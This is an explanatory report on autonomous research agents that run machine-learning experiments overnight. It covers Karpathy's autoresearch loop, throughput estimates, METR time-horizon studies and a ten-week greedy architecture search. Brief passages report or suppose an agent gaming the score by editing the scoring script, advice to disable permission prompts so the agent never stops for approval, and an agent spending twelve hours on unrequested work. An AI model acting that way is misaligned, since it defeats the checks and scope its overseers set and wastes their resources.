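# Autonomous research agents that run experiments overnight: throughput, bottlenecks and reliability

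## How an agent runs experiments without a person

An autonomous research agent is a program that runs experiments, reads the results and chooses the next experiment unsupervised. It combines a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, with software that lets the model edit files and run commands. The best-known agents try to improve the code that trains another, much smaller machine learning model. Since early 2026, researchers and hobbyists have left such agents running overnight and found about a hundred finished experiments in the morning.

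Much of the interest in autonomous research agents goes back to autoresearch, a small piece of free software that Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. Karpathy was a founding employee of OpenAI, later led AI at Tesla and now works independently. An agent's value depends on how many useful experiments it can run in the available machine time, and on whether the improvements it finds overnight still hold when a person checks them.

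### What a machine-learning experiment is

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, that are set by training. To train a language model, the training code feeds in stretches of text, has the model predict what comes next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this thousands of times. The code also specifies the model's design, such as the number of layers, and settings called hyperparameters. Two examples are the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, and the batch size, which is the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment. An experiment changes something in the code or the training data, trains a model, and compares it with one trained without the change.

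The comparison needs text that the model has not trained on, because a model can do well on familiar text by memorising it. Researchers therefore keep some data out of training and choose between versions by their performance on it, called the validation score. Choosing this way makes the score weaker evidence, because among enough versions a few will suit the validation data by luck. To guard against this, the researcher runs a held-out test once, at the end, on data or tasks that played no part in the choosing.

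Chance also affects the score through random choices in training, such as the starting values of the parameters. A number called the seed fixes these choices, and changing it shifts the score slightly even if the method stays the same. For example, nanochat's *Leaderboard* is the record file of an earlier Karpathy project for training small language models. Karpathy ran one unchanged command seven times and got scores between 0.251 and 0.268 on a collection of 22 language tests. The size of the chance differences between identical set-ups is called the noise floor, and a single result that beats its rival by less than that is weak evidence of a better method.

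Before autoresearch, Karpathy did this work by hand. *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025) describes the routine of changing something in the code, training a 12-layer model for about five minutes, looking at the graphs and repeating. Training the 12-layer model is a proxy run, a small experiment that takes little compute and stands in for a large one. The researcher hopes for transfer, meaning that a change which helps the small model will also help the large one. The researcher waits while the model trains, and the machine then sits idle until the researcher notices that the run has ended, thinks of another change and writes it. The machine also sits idle after the researcher goes home in the evening. An unattended agent removes most of this idle time. That raises throughput, the number of experiments with a usable result per unit of time, even if the agent's ideas are no better than the researcher's.

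### Three files and one number

Karpathy built the public version of the system for a single Nvidia GPU, the type of processor on which most AI training runs. Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, explains that only three files matter. The file prepare.py downloads the training text, builds the tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens, the short pieces a language model works with) and contains the function that computes the validation score. Nobody edits it during a session. The file train.py contains the model, the optimiser that adjusts the parameters, and the training loop. The agent may rewrite any part of train.py but no other file. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, puts the code at 630 lines, orders of magnitude less than the training code of a leading commercial model. The person edits program.md, a page of plain-English instructions. To start a session, the person opens an ordinary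 coding agent such as Claude or Codex in the folder and asks it to read program.md and begin work.

The score is bits per byte on the validation text. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it, and the score adds up how surprising the real text was under those probabilities:

bits per byte = −(1/B) × Σ log₂ p(token | earlier tokens)

Here B is the length of the validation text in bytes, and a byte is about one English letter. A lower score is better. A score of 1 means the model gave each correct byte a probability of one half, on geometric average. Dividing by bytes allows a fair comparison between models that split text into different tokens. A tokenizer with a large vocabulary produces fewer and longer tokens, each harder to predict, so measuring error per token would make such a model look worse than it is.

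Each run trains for five minutes by the clock, not counting start-up. The experiment loop, the repeated cycle of proposing a change, running it, measuring and deciding, then goes as follows:

```
run train.py unchanged; its score is the current best
repeat until a person interrupts:
    edit train.py to try one idea
    save the edit as a commit in git
    run train.py (training stops after 5 minutes)
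    if the run crashes:
        attempt a few repairs; failing that, give up on the idea
    if the run takes more than 10 minutes in all:
        kill it and count it as a failure
    add a line to the log: commit, score, memory used,
        keep / discard / crash, short description
    if the score is lower than the current best:
        keep the commit; it becomes the current best
    otherwise:
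        reset train.py to the current best
```

Git is the standard tool for storing successive versions of code, and a commit is one stored version. The current best is the version with the best score so far, and every new change starts from it. The last four lines of the loop are the keep-or-discard rule.

One change from Karpathy's published progress chart, which Garry's List reproduces with its labels, illustrates the loop. After running the baseline and getting its score, the agent changes one number in train.py to halve the batch, the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment, from 524,000 tokens to 262,000. It commits the edit and starts the run. The model now makes about twice as many adjustments in the five minutes, though each is based on a rougher estimate of the error. When training stops, the function in prepare.py scores the model on the validation text. The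 score is lower than the baseline, which is an improvement, so the agent logs the change as a "keep". Its later edits, such as a longer phase of falling learning rate at the end of training, build on the smaller batch. If the score had been higher, the agent would have reset the file and left only a line in the log to record the idea.

Some instructions in program.md address the agent's own limits. A version of Karpathy's *autoresearch* for Apple computers requires the agent to send training output to a file. Otherwise, thousands of lines of progress messages would fill the agent's context, the text a language model can take into account at one time. Git doesn't track the log, so undoing a failed edit with a reset doesn't erase the record of the failure.

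The agent also has to weigh simplicity. A gain of 0.001 bits per byte that adds twenty lines of awkward code is probably not worth keeping, but the same gain from deleting code is worth keeping, as is an unchanged score with much simpler code. The keep-or-discard rule therefore takes more judgment than the pseudocode suggests, and two agents with the same scores could keep different changes.

### What the rules buy, and at what price

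Karpathy gives two reasons for fixing each run at five minutes. Runs are directly comparable however the agent changes the model's size or design, and the search finds the best model for the user's own machine within that time limit. The fixed length also makes the number of experiments predictable, at about twelve an hour and a hundred during a night's sleep. Karpathy acknowledges the drawback that results from different types of machine are not comparable.

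The five-minute limit affects which ideas win. It favours anything that lets the model take more steps in that time over slower methods that would do better after an hour. The New Guard ran 127 experiments on a laptop GPU with a third of the memory that Karpathy's set-up assumes, and reported that every sophisticated technique made the score worse and only making the model faster helped. Halving the batch size also helped in the five-minute runs on one GPU. A month earlier, in runs of nearly three hours with a 26-layer model on eight GPUs, Karpathy had found that doubling it from half a million to a million tokens saved time. Both findings can be right, since each applies to a particular model size, training length and hardware. A setting copied from the overnight log into a longer run may therefore make that run worse.

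Restricting edits to one file keeps the search manageable and lets a person review each edit in the morning, but it also rules out some of the most valuable changes. The largest single step on nanochat's leaderboard between January and early March 2026 was a switch to a different training dataset, which cut the time to reach the target from 2.76 hours to 2.02. A user named ddudek discovered that the dataset helped, after Karpathy had tried several others without success. An autoresearch agent could not have made this discovery without breaking the rules, because the dataset is chosen in prepare.py.

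The agent is told not to edit prepare.py because, with access to the measurement, it could game the score, which means lowering the number without improving the model. For example, it could swap in easier validation text or alter the calculation. The protection is fairly weak, because it is only an instruction and the agent is free to rewrite the script that prints the score at the end of a run.

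A single score lets the agent judge experiments overnight without asking anyone, but it leaves out everything else a user might want from a model. VentureBeat reports two doubts from the project's discussion page. One user asked whether a fall from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte would be noticeable in practice. That fall means the average probability of the correct byte rises from 50.1% to 51.1%. Karpathy answered that the aim is performance for a given amount of computing and that "these are real and substantial gains". Another user worried that so many experiments would "spoil" the validation set. This objection is harder to answer, because the keep-or-discard rule accepts a better score even when it is due to luck.

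Working from a single best version keeps the agent's bookkeeping simple and lets each gain build on earlier ones. But the agent discards an idea that hurts results on its first test, even if it would help in combination with another. The public release also tests only one idea at a time, although other users soon gave an agent 16 GPUs to test several at once.

The last instruction is never to stop. Once the loop is running, the agent must not ask whether to continue, because "the human might be asleep" and an unanswered question would leave the GPU idle until morning. If it runs out of ideas, it should reread the code, combine earlier near-misses or try something more radical. Verdent confirms that this instruction is in capitals in Karpathy's original file. Kahn's article mentions a stopping criterion among the instructions, but the loop has a time limit only for each run, not for the whole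 session. Karpathy also advises users to disable the coding agent's permissions, presumably so that it doesn't stop to ask for approval before each command.

An agent that never asks for guidance can also go wrong for a long time. Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, left one running overnight to reduce a model's memory use. By morning it had switched to studying how few of the model's weights it could keep without losing performance, and had spent twelve hours of computing on this unrequested work.

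### What the first runs found

The public logs cover sessions of about a night. In *Auto-research*, adlrocha reports that one ran for 10.5 hours on an H100, Nvidia's data-centre GPU. The progress chart from Karpathy's repository shows 83 experiments with 15 kept changes. In another overnight session, the agent completed 126 experiments and lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697, a fall of 2.8%. Part of that fall came from changes found in an earlier session, including the halved batch and a ninth layer, which the agent applied first. It then moved on to weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) and the parameters' starting values. Some earlier findings failed to repeat. For example, a gradual rise in the learning rate over the first 5% of training had been kept before but did not help this time.

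These sessions improved a deliberately plain starting point. Karpathy's two-day run was a harder test, because he had already tuned its target, nanochat, by hand. The agent, a private version of autoresearch, experimented on the 12-layer model. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), it tried roughly 700 changes, and about 20 lowered the validation loss. That 3% success rate, compared with 18% on the progress chart, is about what one would expect if the easy gains had already been made. VentureBeat reports that the agent found oversights in attention scaling and regularisation that Karpathy had missed.

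Karpathy then applied the kept changes to a 24-layer model and measured nanochat's "time to GPT-2". This is how long a machine with eight H100s takes to train a model that beats OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) on CORE, the combined score for the 22 language tests mentioned above. The time fell by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

The leaderboard entry for this record allows a closer look:

| | Before (4 March 2026) | After (9 March 2026) |
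|---|---|---|
| Time to GPT-2 | 2.02 hours | 1.80 hours |
| Training tokens per parameter | 9.5 | 8.7 |
| Validation score, bits per byte | 0.71854 | 0.71808 |
| Average CORE score (GPT-2: 0.2565) | 0.2571, seven runs | 0.2690, five runs |

Most of the saving came from training on less text. Karpathy shortened the training by 8% and stopped there because the validation score was by then only just better than the old one. If the agent's changes didn't change the number of parameters, the other 3% or so came from processing the text faster.

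The CORE averages are the best evidence that the gain is real. The agent had selected its changes by validation loss on a smaller model, so CORE's language tests are close to a held-out test. Single runs of the old version spanned a range of 0.016, and chance would not usually produce a difference of 0.012 between averages of five and seven runs. The result also shows that the changes transfer from 12 layers to 24, within one family of models and on one dataset.

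The comparison is between nanochat before and after the changes. It doesn't include a conventional search program or a human researcher given the same two days and 700 runs. The 1.80 hours cover only the final model's training steps, not the two days of searching. The entry gives only the combined effect of the changes, so some of the twenty may have contributed nothing on the larger model. Karpathy chose the training length and carried out the five confirming runs, although the nanochat leaderboard credits every improvement in the new code to "fully autonomous" research.

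The main dispute was over the missing comparison with conventional search. In the online thread *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch* (hopechong, 2026), the commenter janalsncm argued that Bayesian optimisation would have found the vast majority of the agent's changes much faster. This older technique fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next settings to try. Karpathy called the general comparison with hyperparameter tuning short-sighted, arguing that the agent can change the code in any way and learns as it goes. He conceded, however, that without more specific instructions the agent seems to default to something like hyperparameter tuning.

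Karpathy's counter-example was a second round, which cut the time from 1.80 hours to 1.65. He had told the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, another project devoted to training a small model quickly. The agent came back with more tuning and with new components for the model, some of which helped. Apidog lists the resulting record with a CORE score of 0.2626, still above the target. The example supports Karpathy's claim that the agent can do more than tune settings, because a search over a list of settings cannot write a new component. It also shows how much depended on one line added to program.md, which sent the agent to ideas other people had already collected. Neither side in the thread tested whether Bayesian optimisation would have matched the first round.

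Other early reports offer less evidence. Kahn relates that Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, wrote on X that 37 overnight experiments on company data had improved performance by 19%. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, mentions the nanochat speed-up among "anecdotes about autonomous contributions" to AI research. "Anecdote" seems the right word for a before-and-after result from one project.

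### Earlier automated search

Researchers automated parts of this routine long before language models could write usable code. The simplest method is grid search, in which a person lists a few values for each setting and a program tries every combination. First Break AI's *Autoresearch* (2026) gives the example of three learning rates, three batch sizes and three depths, which makes 27 combinations. Random search tries a random sample of the combinations, and Bayesian optimisation uses earlier results to choose which to try next. Neural architecture search applies the same idea to the model's design, with a menu of building blocks in place of a list of numbers. In all of these methods, known together as AutoML, a person fixes the search space beforehand, so the program cannot find anything that person did not think to include. An agent can reach changes these methods cannot, because its search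 space is any working version of train.py. When critics said that autoresearch had rediscovered AutoML, Karpathy replied that the older architecture search was so weak by comparison as to be useless. That is too dismissive, since the older methods remain efficient for questions such as which learning rate to use.

Language models were already writing candidate programs in FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023. An automatic evaluator scored these short programs, and the best went back to the model as examples for the next attempt. The method found new constructions in pure mathematics. The AI Scientist, from the Japanese company Sakana AI in 2024, used language models for every stage of machine-learning research, from the idea through the code and experiments to a written paper. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) extended the FunSearch approach to whole code files, and METR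 lists its faster GPU routines beside the nanochat result. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve maintain a population of competing programs and generate new ones from several of them. Autoresearch develops a single version, using a selection rule that *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* describes as "elitist keep-or-revert". This is a cruder search method, but anyone with one GPU and a subscription to a coding agent could try it right away.

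## How many experiments fit into a night

Most changes to a training program fail, so a search that tests one change at a time needs many tests. A short formula gives the number an agent can complete:

usable results = (machines × hours × share of time in use × share of runs that succeed) ÷ length of one cycle

A cycle lasts from one choice of experiment to the next and includes thinking and editing, set-up, the training run and reading the result. The share of time in use falls when the loop stalls, such as when the connection to the language model drops. A run counts as successful if it produces a score that the agent can compare with earlier ones, even if the score is bad. Runs that crash or exceed the time limit don't count.

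If each five-minute run needs another minute of overhead, one GPU can produce 480 ÷ 6 = 80 results in eight hours, provided nothing breaks. If one run in ten crashes, the total falls to 72, and if the loop is also idle for a tenth of the night, it falls to about 65. Karpathy's estimate of a hundred runs a night leaves no time for anything except training.

With the same minute of overhead, runs of two and a half hours give 480 ÷ 151 = 3.2 results, or three in practice, because a run still going in the morning has no final score. A single crash eliminates about a third of the night's results.

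Some reported nights produced more than 80 experiments and others fewer. VentureBeat reports 126 experiments for one of Karpathy's sessions. At five minutes each, these would need 10.5 hours of training, so either the night was long or some runs ended early. *What 200+ autonomous machine learning experiments taught us* (Mahmud, 2026) describes an agent at the mortgage company Rocket that ran more than 220 experiments on an existing company model in twelve hours, or about one every 3.3 minutes. An autoresearch user writing on HackerNoon got just over 40 in a night. If that night lasted eight hours, each cycle took about twelve minutes, and less than half of that was training. Slow start-up, slow scoring on a small GPU and repeated crashes could each have taken up the rest. If every run lasted until autoresearch's ten-minute cut-off, only 48 would fit into eight hours.

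### Where the agent saves time

An agent saves only the idle time between runs, so the gain is larger when runs are short. If a researcher takes 15 minutes between runs and an agent takes one, five-minute runs give cycles of 20 and 6 minutes, and the agent completes 3.3 times as many experiments per hour. With runs of two and a half hours, the cycles are 165 and 151 minutes, and the agent completes only 9% more.

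The table extends the comparison to 24 hours on one machine, for a researcher who works eight hours and leaves the last run going overnight.

| Length of run | Researcher | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 24 | 240 |
| 2.5 hours | 3 | 9 |
| 20 hours | 1 | 1 |

The fifteen-minute figure is an assumption, and a slower researcher would make the agent look better. But the researcher's speed during the day has little effect on the last row, because when a run takes most of a day, a person can start it before going home and lose little time.

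Even with short runs, a person can keep the machine busy all night without an agent. A script that works through 80 prepared settings, as grid search does, has the same throughput as the agent loop. Unlike the script, the agent reads each result before choosing the next experiment and can repair code that crashes. The number of experiments per night doesn't measure either ability, so a high number is a reason to automate but only a weak reason to prefer an agent to older methods.

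### Experiments, usable results and findings

The number of experiments an overnight agent runs does not measure progress, though people often report it as if it did. An experiment is a run the agent started. A usable result is a run that ended with a comparable score. A finding is a change that still helps when someone tests it again, preferably on a task the search never saw. By these definitions, the roughly 700 experiments in Karpathy's two-day session established one finding, that the kept changes helped when tested together.

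*How to maximise our AI experiment throughput*, by a machine-learning researcher, makes a similar distinction. It aims to maximise the number of useful results a team gets per month, and adds that "we're looking for insights" rather than results. A monthly count reflects the time people spend deciding what to test and interpreting the results, which a count of jobs per night leaves out.

The number of findings depends on how many experiments run and how likely each is to succeed. *Three mathematical models for machine learning and high-throughput experimentation* (2023), a post about automated materials research, treats these as separate variables, N and p. If every experiment has the same independent chance p of yielding an improvement, N experiments yield pN improvements on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At the 3% success rate of Karpathy's nanochat session, a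 night of 80 experiments would yield 2.4 kept changes on average, with a 91% chance of at least one, compared with a 9% chance for a night of three long experiments.

By the same formula, a researcher who runs 24 experiments a day and succeeds with 10% of them gets 2.4 improvements, as many as the agent gets from 80 experiments. According to the post, automation should increase both the number of experiments, by shortening the delay between them, and the success rate, by using the results to choose better ones.

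It also warns that identical, independent chances describe many real problems poorly. The loop is a clear example. Its success rate tends to fall as the easy gains run out, so the tenth night will probably bring less improvement than the first.

Running more experiments also has diminishing returns when only the best one matters. If the effects of the agent's ideas follow a bell curve, the best of ten ideas will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, the best of a hundred about 2.5, and the best of a thousand about 3.2. Going from a hundred experiments to a thousand takes 900 more runs but improves the best result less than going from ten to a hundred does.

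Checking results can take much longer than running the experiments. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR tests AI models on long computer tasks. Each model attempts every task six times, and the roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day. In practice, the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need fixing, and reviewers have to examine runs in which the model may have gamed the score, so a result that METR is willing to publish typically takes at least one to two weeks. These runs test agents rather than train models, but whoever reads an overnight log in the morning faces the same problem.

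A night may also be too short to show which agent is better. The AI company Prime Intellect ran agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed validation loss in as few steps as possible. The agents started from code that needed 3,290 steps, and the latest claimed record was 2,600. After 24 hours, three of the agents had reached between 3,234 and 3,240 steps, closing 7% or 8% of the gap. Two of them, running GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, got no further and finished within two days. The third ran for 3.7 days and closed 28%. The first-day gains were only slightly larger than the effect of how the starting code was checked. It qualifies for the contest's leaderboard at 3,250 steps, but needed 40 more to pass Prime Intellect's stricter check.

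### How many experiments people run

Good figures for human researchers are scarce. Reliable Data Engineering, a website that explains autoresearch, estimates that a typical researcher runs three to five experiments a day, allowing for time spent on thinking, debugging, meetings and lunch, but it gives no source. At that rate, an agent's hundred experiments would take a person four to seven working weeks.

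An older estimate, for whole teams, comes from the product-management author Marty Cagan, who claimed that strong teams test 10 to 20 or more product ideas a week. The data scientist mikiobraun (2022) discussed this claim in *How the data science toolset is getting in the way*. mikiobraun had never seen a team come close to that rate and thought it "absolutely unrealistic" for data science because a typical project has so many steps. The post's title gives a lower target of five to ten.

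Neither figure is a measurement, and neither refers to five-minute training runs. A product test or a data-science project may involve collecting data and writing new software, which the autoresearch agent never has to do. On the assumptions above, a researcher who did nothing but run short experiments could manage two dozen a day. The popular claim that an agent does a month's work in a night rests mostly on comparing short experiments with longer ones.

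### People and models on the same tasks

Comparing people and models on the same task is more informative. METR did this in 2024 with RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. The best agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts were narrowly ahead with eight hours and scored twice as high with 32. Those agents are now several generations old.

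By contrast, METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. Optimisation means improving a measured number as far as possible, which is also what an overnight loop does. Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reported that nine agents outperformed two human researchers on a more open problem.

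The same update reports time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time for each task, then finds where the curve crosses 50%. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and Kinniment and colleagues estimate that it now doubles every 3.6 months.

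A 27-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not how long an agent can work unattended. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write working code at the first attempt. An agent four times as fast as a person would finish a 27-hour task in about seven hours, so one such task would fit into a night, with an even chance of success.

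A long night of experiments isn't necessarily a long task. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a problem that you can understand only if you remember the earlier ones. An autoresearch session resembles this only to the extent that the agent uses what it learned from previous experiments. If the agent simply tries one setting after another, the session is a series of short tasks, and METR's time horizon does little to predict how well it will go.

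Failures also cluster on particular tasks. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. When such an agent fails a task, a second attempt will often fail too, so using a single average success rate in the throughput formula can overstate the value of retrying.

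The accuracy of the horizons depends on the human times used to calculate them. For most tasks in the earlier suite, METR paid professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to work as quickly as they could. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. The participants were new to each task, so a horizon reflects how long the work would take a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code would probably be quicker.

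Timing people on long tasks is expensive. The earlier suite of 228 tasks, described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that were supposed to take eight hours or more, and estimates for the other 26. By May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. Measuring beyond that required the harder tasks in the November update.

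Two outside analyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through METR's calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the new 27-hour figure anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could also change the doubling time.

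In the other analysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examines whether the time a task takes people is a good measure of its difficulty for a model. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Below two minutes and above 30, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, so the problem affects comparisons with early models more than comparisons among recent ones.

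A smaller METR pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), measured how much human time a better model saves. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts an existing model.) METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a before-and-after anecdote, but the study covers only one task. Both groups also had an AI model, so it doesn't show how either would compare with people working alone.

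### When the answer is hard to check

All of these comparisons use tasks with a clear measure of success, and models do worse on tasks without one. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives a likely reason. Developers improve models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction.

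The gap also appears in ordinary work at AI companies. OpenAI has said that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) calculates that METR-style horizons at an 80% success rate are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. These ratios are rough because Naam infers the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on a general capability index, and that conversion could account for part of the difference. But METR also found in earlier work that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

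METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Designing an evaluation means deciding what to measure and how to tell real success from a high score. Karpathy had already made those decisions for autoresearch when he wrote prepare.py.

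Models are also improving at evaluation design. METR rates newer ones such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", where models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless the bar is lower than what METR's researchers would want for their own work. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. Measuring progress is also slow because a person has to read and judge each answer.

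## Searching one experiment at a time

The results of a night of experiments also depend on where the agent looks for its next idea. Computer scientists call the keep-or-discard rule greedy hill-climbing, because the agent moves from the current best only to something better. A walker in fog who takes only uphill steps will reach the top of some hill, but there may be a higher one across the valley. The top of the lower hill is a local optimum, a point from which every small step makes things worse.

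The invented scores below, in bits per byte, show how an agent gets stuck. Warm-up means raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training.

| | No warm-up | Warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| Normal learning rate | 0.990 | 0.992 |
| High learning rate | 0.995 | 0.980 |

The agent starts at the top left. It tries warm-up, which wastes some steps at a low learning rate, and discards it. It then tries the high learning rate, which makes early training unstable, and discards that too. The best version needs both changes, so the agent can find it only by making both in one experiment. Autoresearch allows this, but twenty possible changes make 190 pairs, which would take about 16 hours to test in five-minute runs.

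*GEAR* (Jeddi, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case, in Karpathy's set-up, of a change that failed at first and helped later. Its agent added a ninth layer in its second experiment, and the score got worse because, with a large batch, the bigger model made too few adjustments in five minutes. The program stored the nine-layer version anyway. After other experiments showed that a smaller batch helped, the agent tried nine layers again and improved the score by 0.0027 bits per byte. Ten layers then also worked. An ordinary keep-or-discard agent also got nine layers to work on a later attempt, since it could still read about the failure in its log, but it tried ten layers twice and failed both times. The greedy rule therefore makes it harder, but not impossible, to return to an old idea.

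### Ten weeks with one agent

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes a greedy search that lasted about ten weeks. One agent tested roughly 100 hypotheses about the design of an image classifier, changing one thing at a time. This took about 150 jobs and 2,400 GPU-hours. A typical run lasted two and a half hours, and the longest lasted six days.

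The classifier was an unusual transformer. Transformers use attention, a mechanism that weighs pieces of the input against each other. In most image models these pieces are patches of the picture, but in this one they were channels, the separate features that the network computes across the whole picture. Safdar and Saadeldin chose this design partly because the agent could not rely on well-known recipes for it.

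The work was divided into phases. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet-1K contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes. A success is a change that the agent kept.

| Phase | Dataset | Parameters | Success rate | Accuracy, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CIFAR-10 | 5.8 million | 36% | 69.67% to 95.10% |
| 1b | CIFAR-10 | 5.8 million | 38% | 95.10% to 96.59% |
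| 2 | CIFAR-100 | 22 million | 32% | 81.34% to 83.37% |
| 3 | ImageNet-1K | 22 million | 12% | 77.65% to 77.91% |

The first change added 21.4 points, about 80% of the total gain on CIFAR-10. It gave each attention block a feedforward layer, a standard part of a transformer. The starting model also had only 1.7 million parameters, so some of the early improvement may have come from making it bigger. The first change probably helped so much more because the starting model was weak than because the idea was exceptional.

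Eight of the next twelve hypotheses succeeded, and then progress nearly stopped. Six of the following 29 succeeded, together adding one point. Two-thirds of that point came from one hypothesis, to switch off two related training techniques, and the last twelve hypotheses all failed. The agent's ideas were still plausible, but almost all were new values for existing settings, and it did not detect that such changes were yielding less.

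Across the project, the agent kept four changes that raised accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, or one more correct picture in ten thousand. Safdar and Saadeldin did not repeat every accepted change with other random seeds, so a few of these improvements may be due to luck.

The agent also became cautious. After a bold idea failed, it made small changes for several turns, even when its instructions allowed another bold attempt, until a person prompted it. In the last phase it had some success with a compressed form of attention from Linformer, a published method. It then tried five variations on that design, all of which failed. It repeatedly wrote in its notes that it should change direction, for example "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but then proposed another variation. The sixth attempt did use a different operator but scored half a point below the current best,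 and Safdar and Saadeldin stopped the project there.

### What ended the plateau

Safdar and Saadeldin ended the first plateau by giving the agent access to research papers and code repositories, telling it that it could change the model's code, and requiring it to cite a source for each hypothesis or label the hypothesis as its own extrapolation. The share of hypotheses that changed code rather than settings rose from 5% to 76%. The success rate rose from 21% during the plateau to 38%, and accuracy rose by another 1.5 points. The largest single gain, 0.6 points, came from adding a classifier partway through the network to give the earlier layers a more direct training signal.

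The agent got access to literature and permission to change code at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Safdar and Saadeldin conclude that the range of actions open to the agent is the most important influence on long-term productivity. Their evidence fits that view, but it also fits a simpler one, that new instructions from a person are enough to get a stuck agent making progress again.

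After the move to a larger model and a harder dataset, the agent kept settings it had tuned on CIFAR-10, and several of them lowered accuracy. The table shows how three changes affected accuracy, in percentage points.

| Change | CIFAR-10, small model | CIFAR-100, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Blending pairs of training pictures (Mixup) | −0.68 | +0.77 |
| Setting the target for the correct class below 100% (label smoothing) | −0.13 | +0.30 |
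| No longer skipping random layers in training (stochastic depth) | +0.46 | −0.60 |

All three techniques make it harder for a model to memorise its training data. A small model with ten classes to learn may not need that help, while a model four times the size can benefit from it. The comparison is inexact because the agent switched off Mixup together with a related technique on CIFAR-10, and the dataset, the model size and parts of the test procedure all changed between phases. Still, these settings were right only for the conditions in which the agent had tested them, like the batch size that helped Karpathy's short runs but not the long ones. The agent began to retune only after Safdar and Saadeldin told it to. They recommend recording the test conditions with every accepted change and retesting the most important changes whenever those conditions shift.

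They deliberately ran one experiment at a time. They argue that parallel experiments blur the effect of each change and make failures harder to diagnose, whereas each result in a sequential run has a clear cause. Working this way was slow, with queueing and training taking up about 90% of the ten weeks. Their argument is a good reason to change one thing at a time but a less convincing reason to avoid parallel runs, because a grid of simultaneous experiments can also test single changes from a common starting version. Running in sequence also lets the agent use each result to choose the next experiment.

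The study covers one agent, one problem and one run. Safdar and Saadeldin did not compare the agent with a human researcher on the same budget, or with the same agent using a different search rule. Another run might have reached its plateau much earlier or later, or got past it without help.

### The rule or the agent

Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of the agent's caution to the keep-or-discard rule. A loop with one current best cannot maintain rival designs, return to an earlier branch or combine two ideas that failed separately, so any agent that follows it will look greedy. They hold the agent itself responsible for retreating after bold attempts failed, because the rules allowed it to be bolder. This division is their judgment, not an experimental result.

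Agents with more freedom behave similarly, which suggests that the rule is only part of the cause. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two projects in which the agents could have handed the problem to a fresh copy with no memory of the failing approach. They reran experiments and added checks, but neither agent abandoned its project, even though their own reviews were repeatedly negative. One agent failed to build a detector and then argued that no such detector could exist. The requirement to deliver a paper may have encouraged this.

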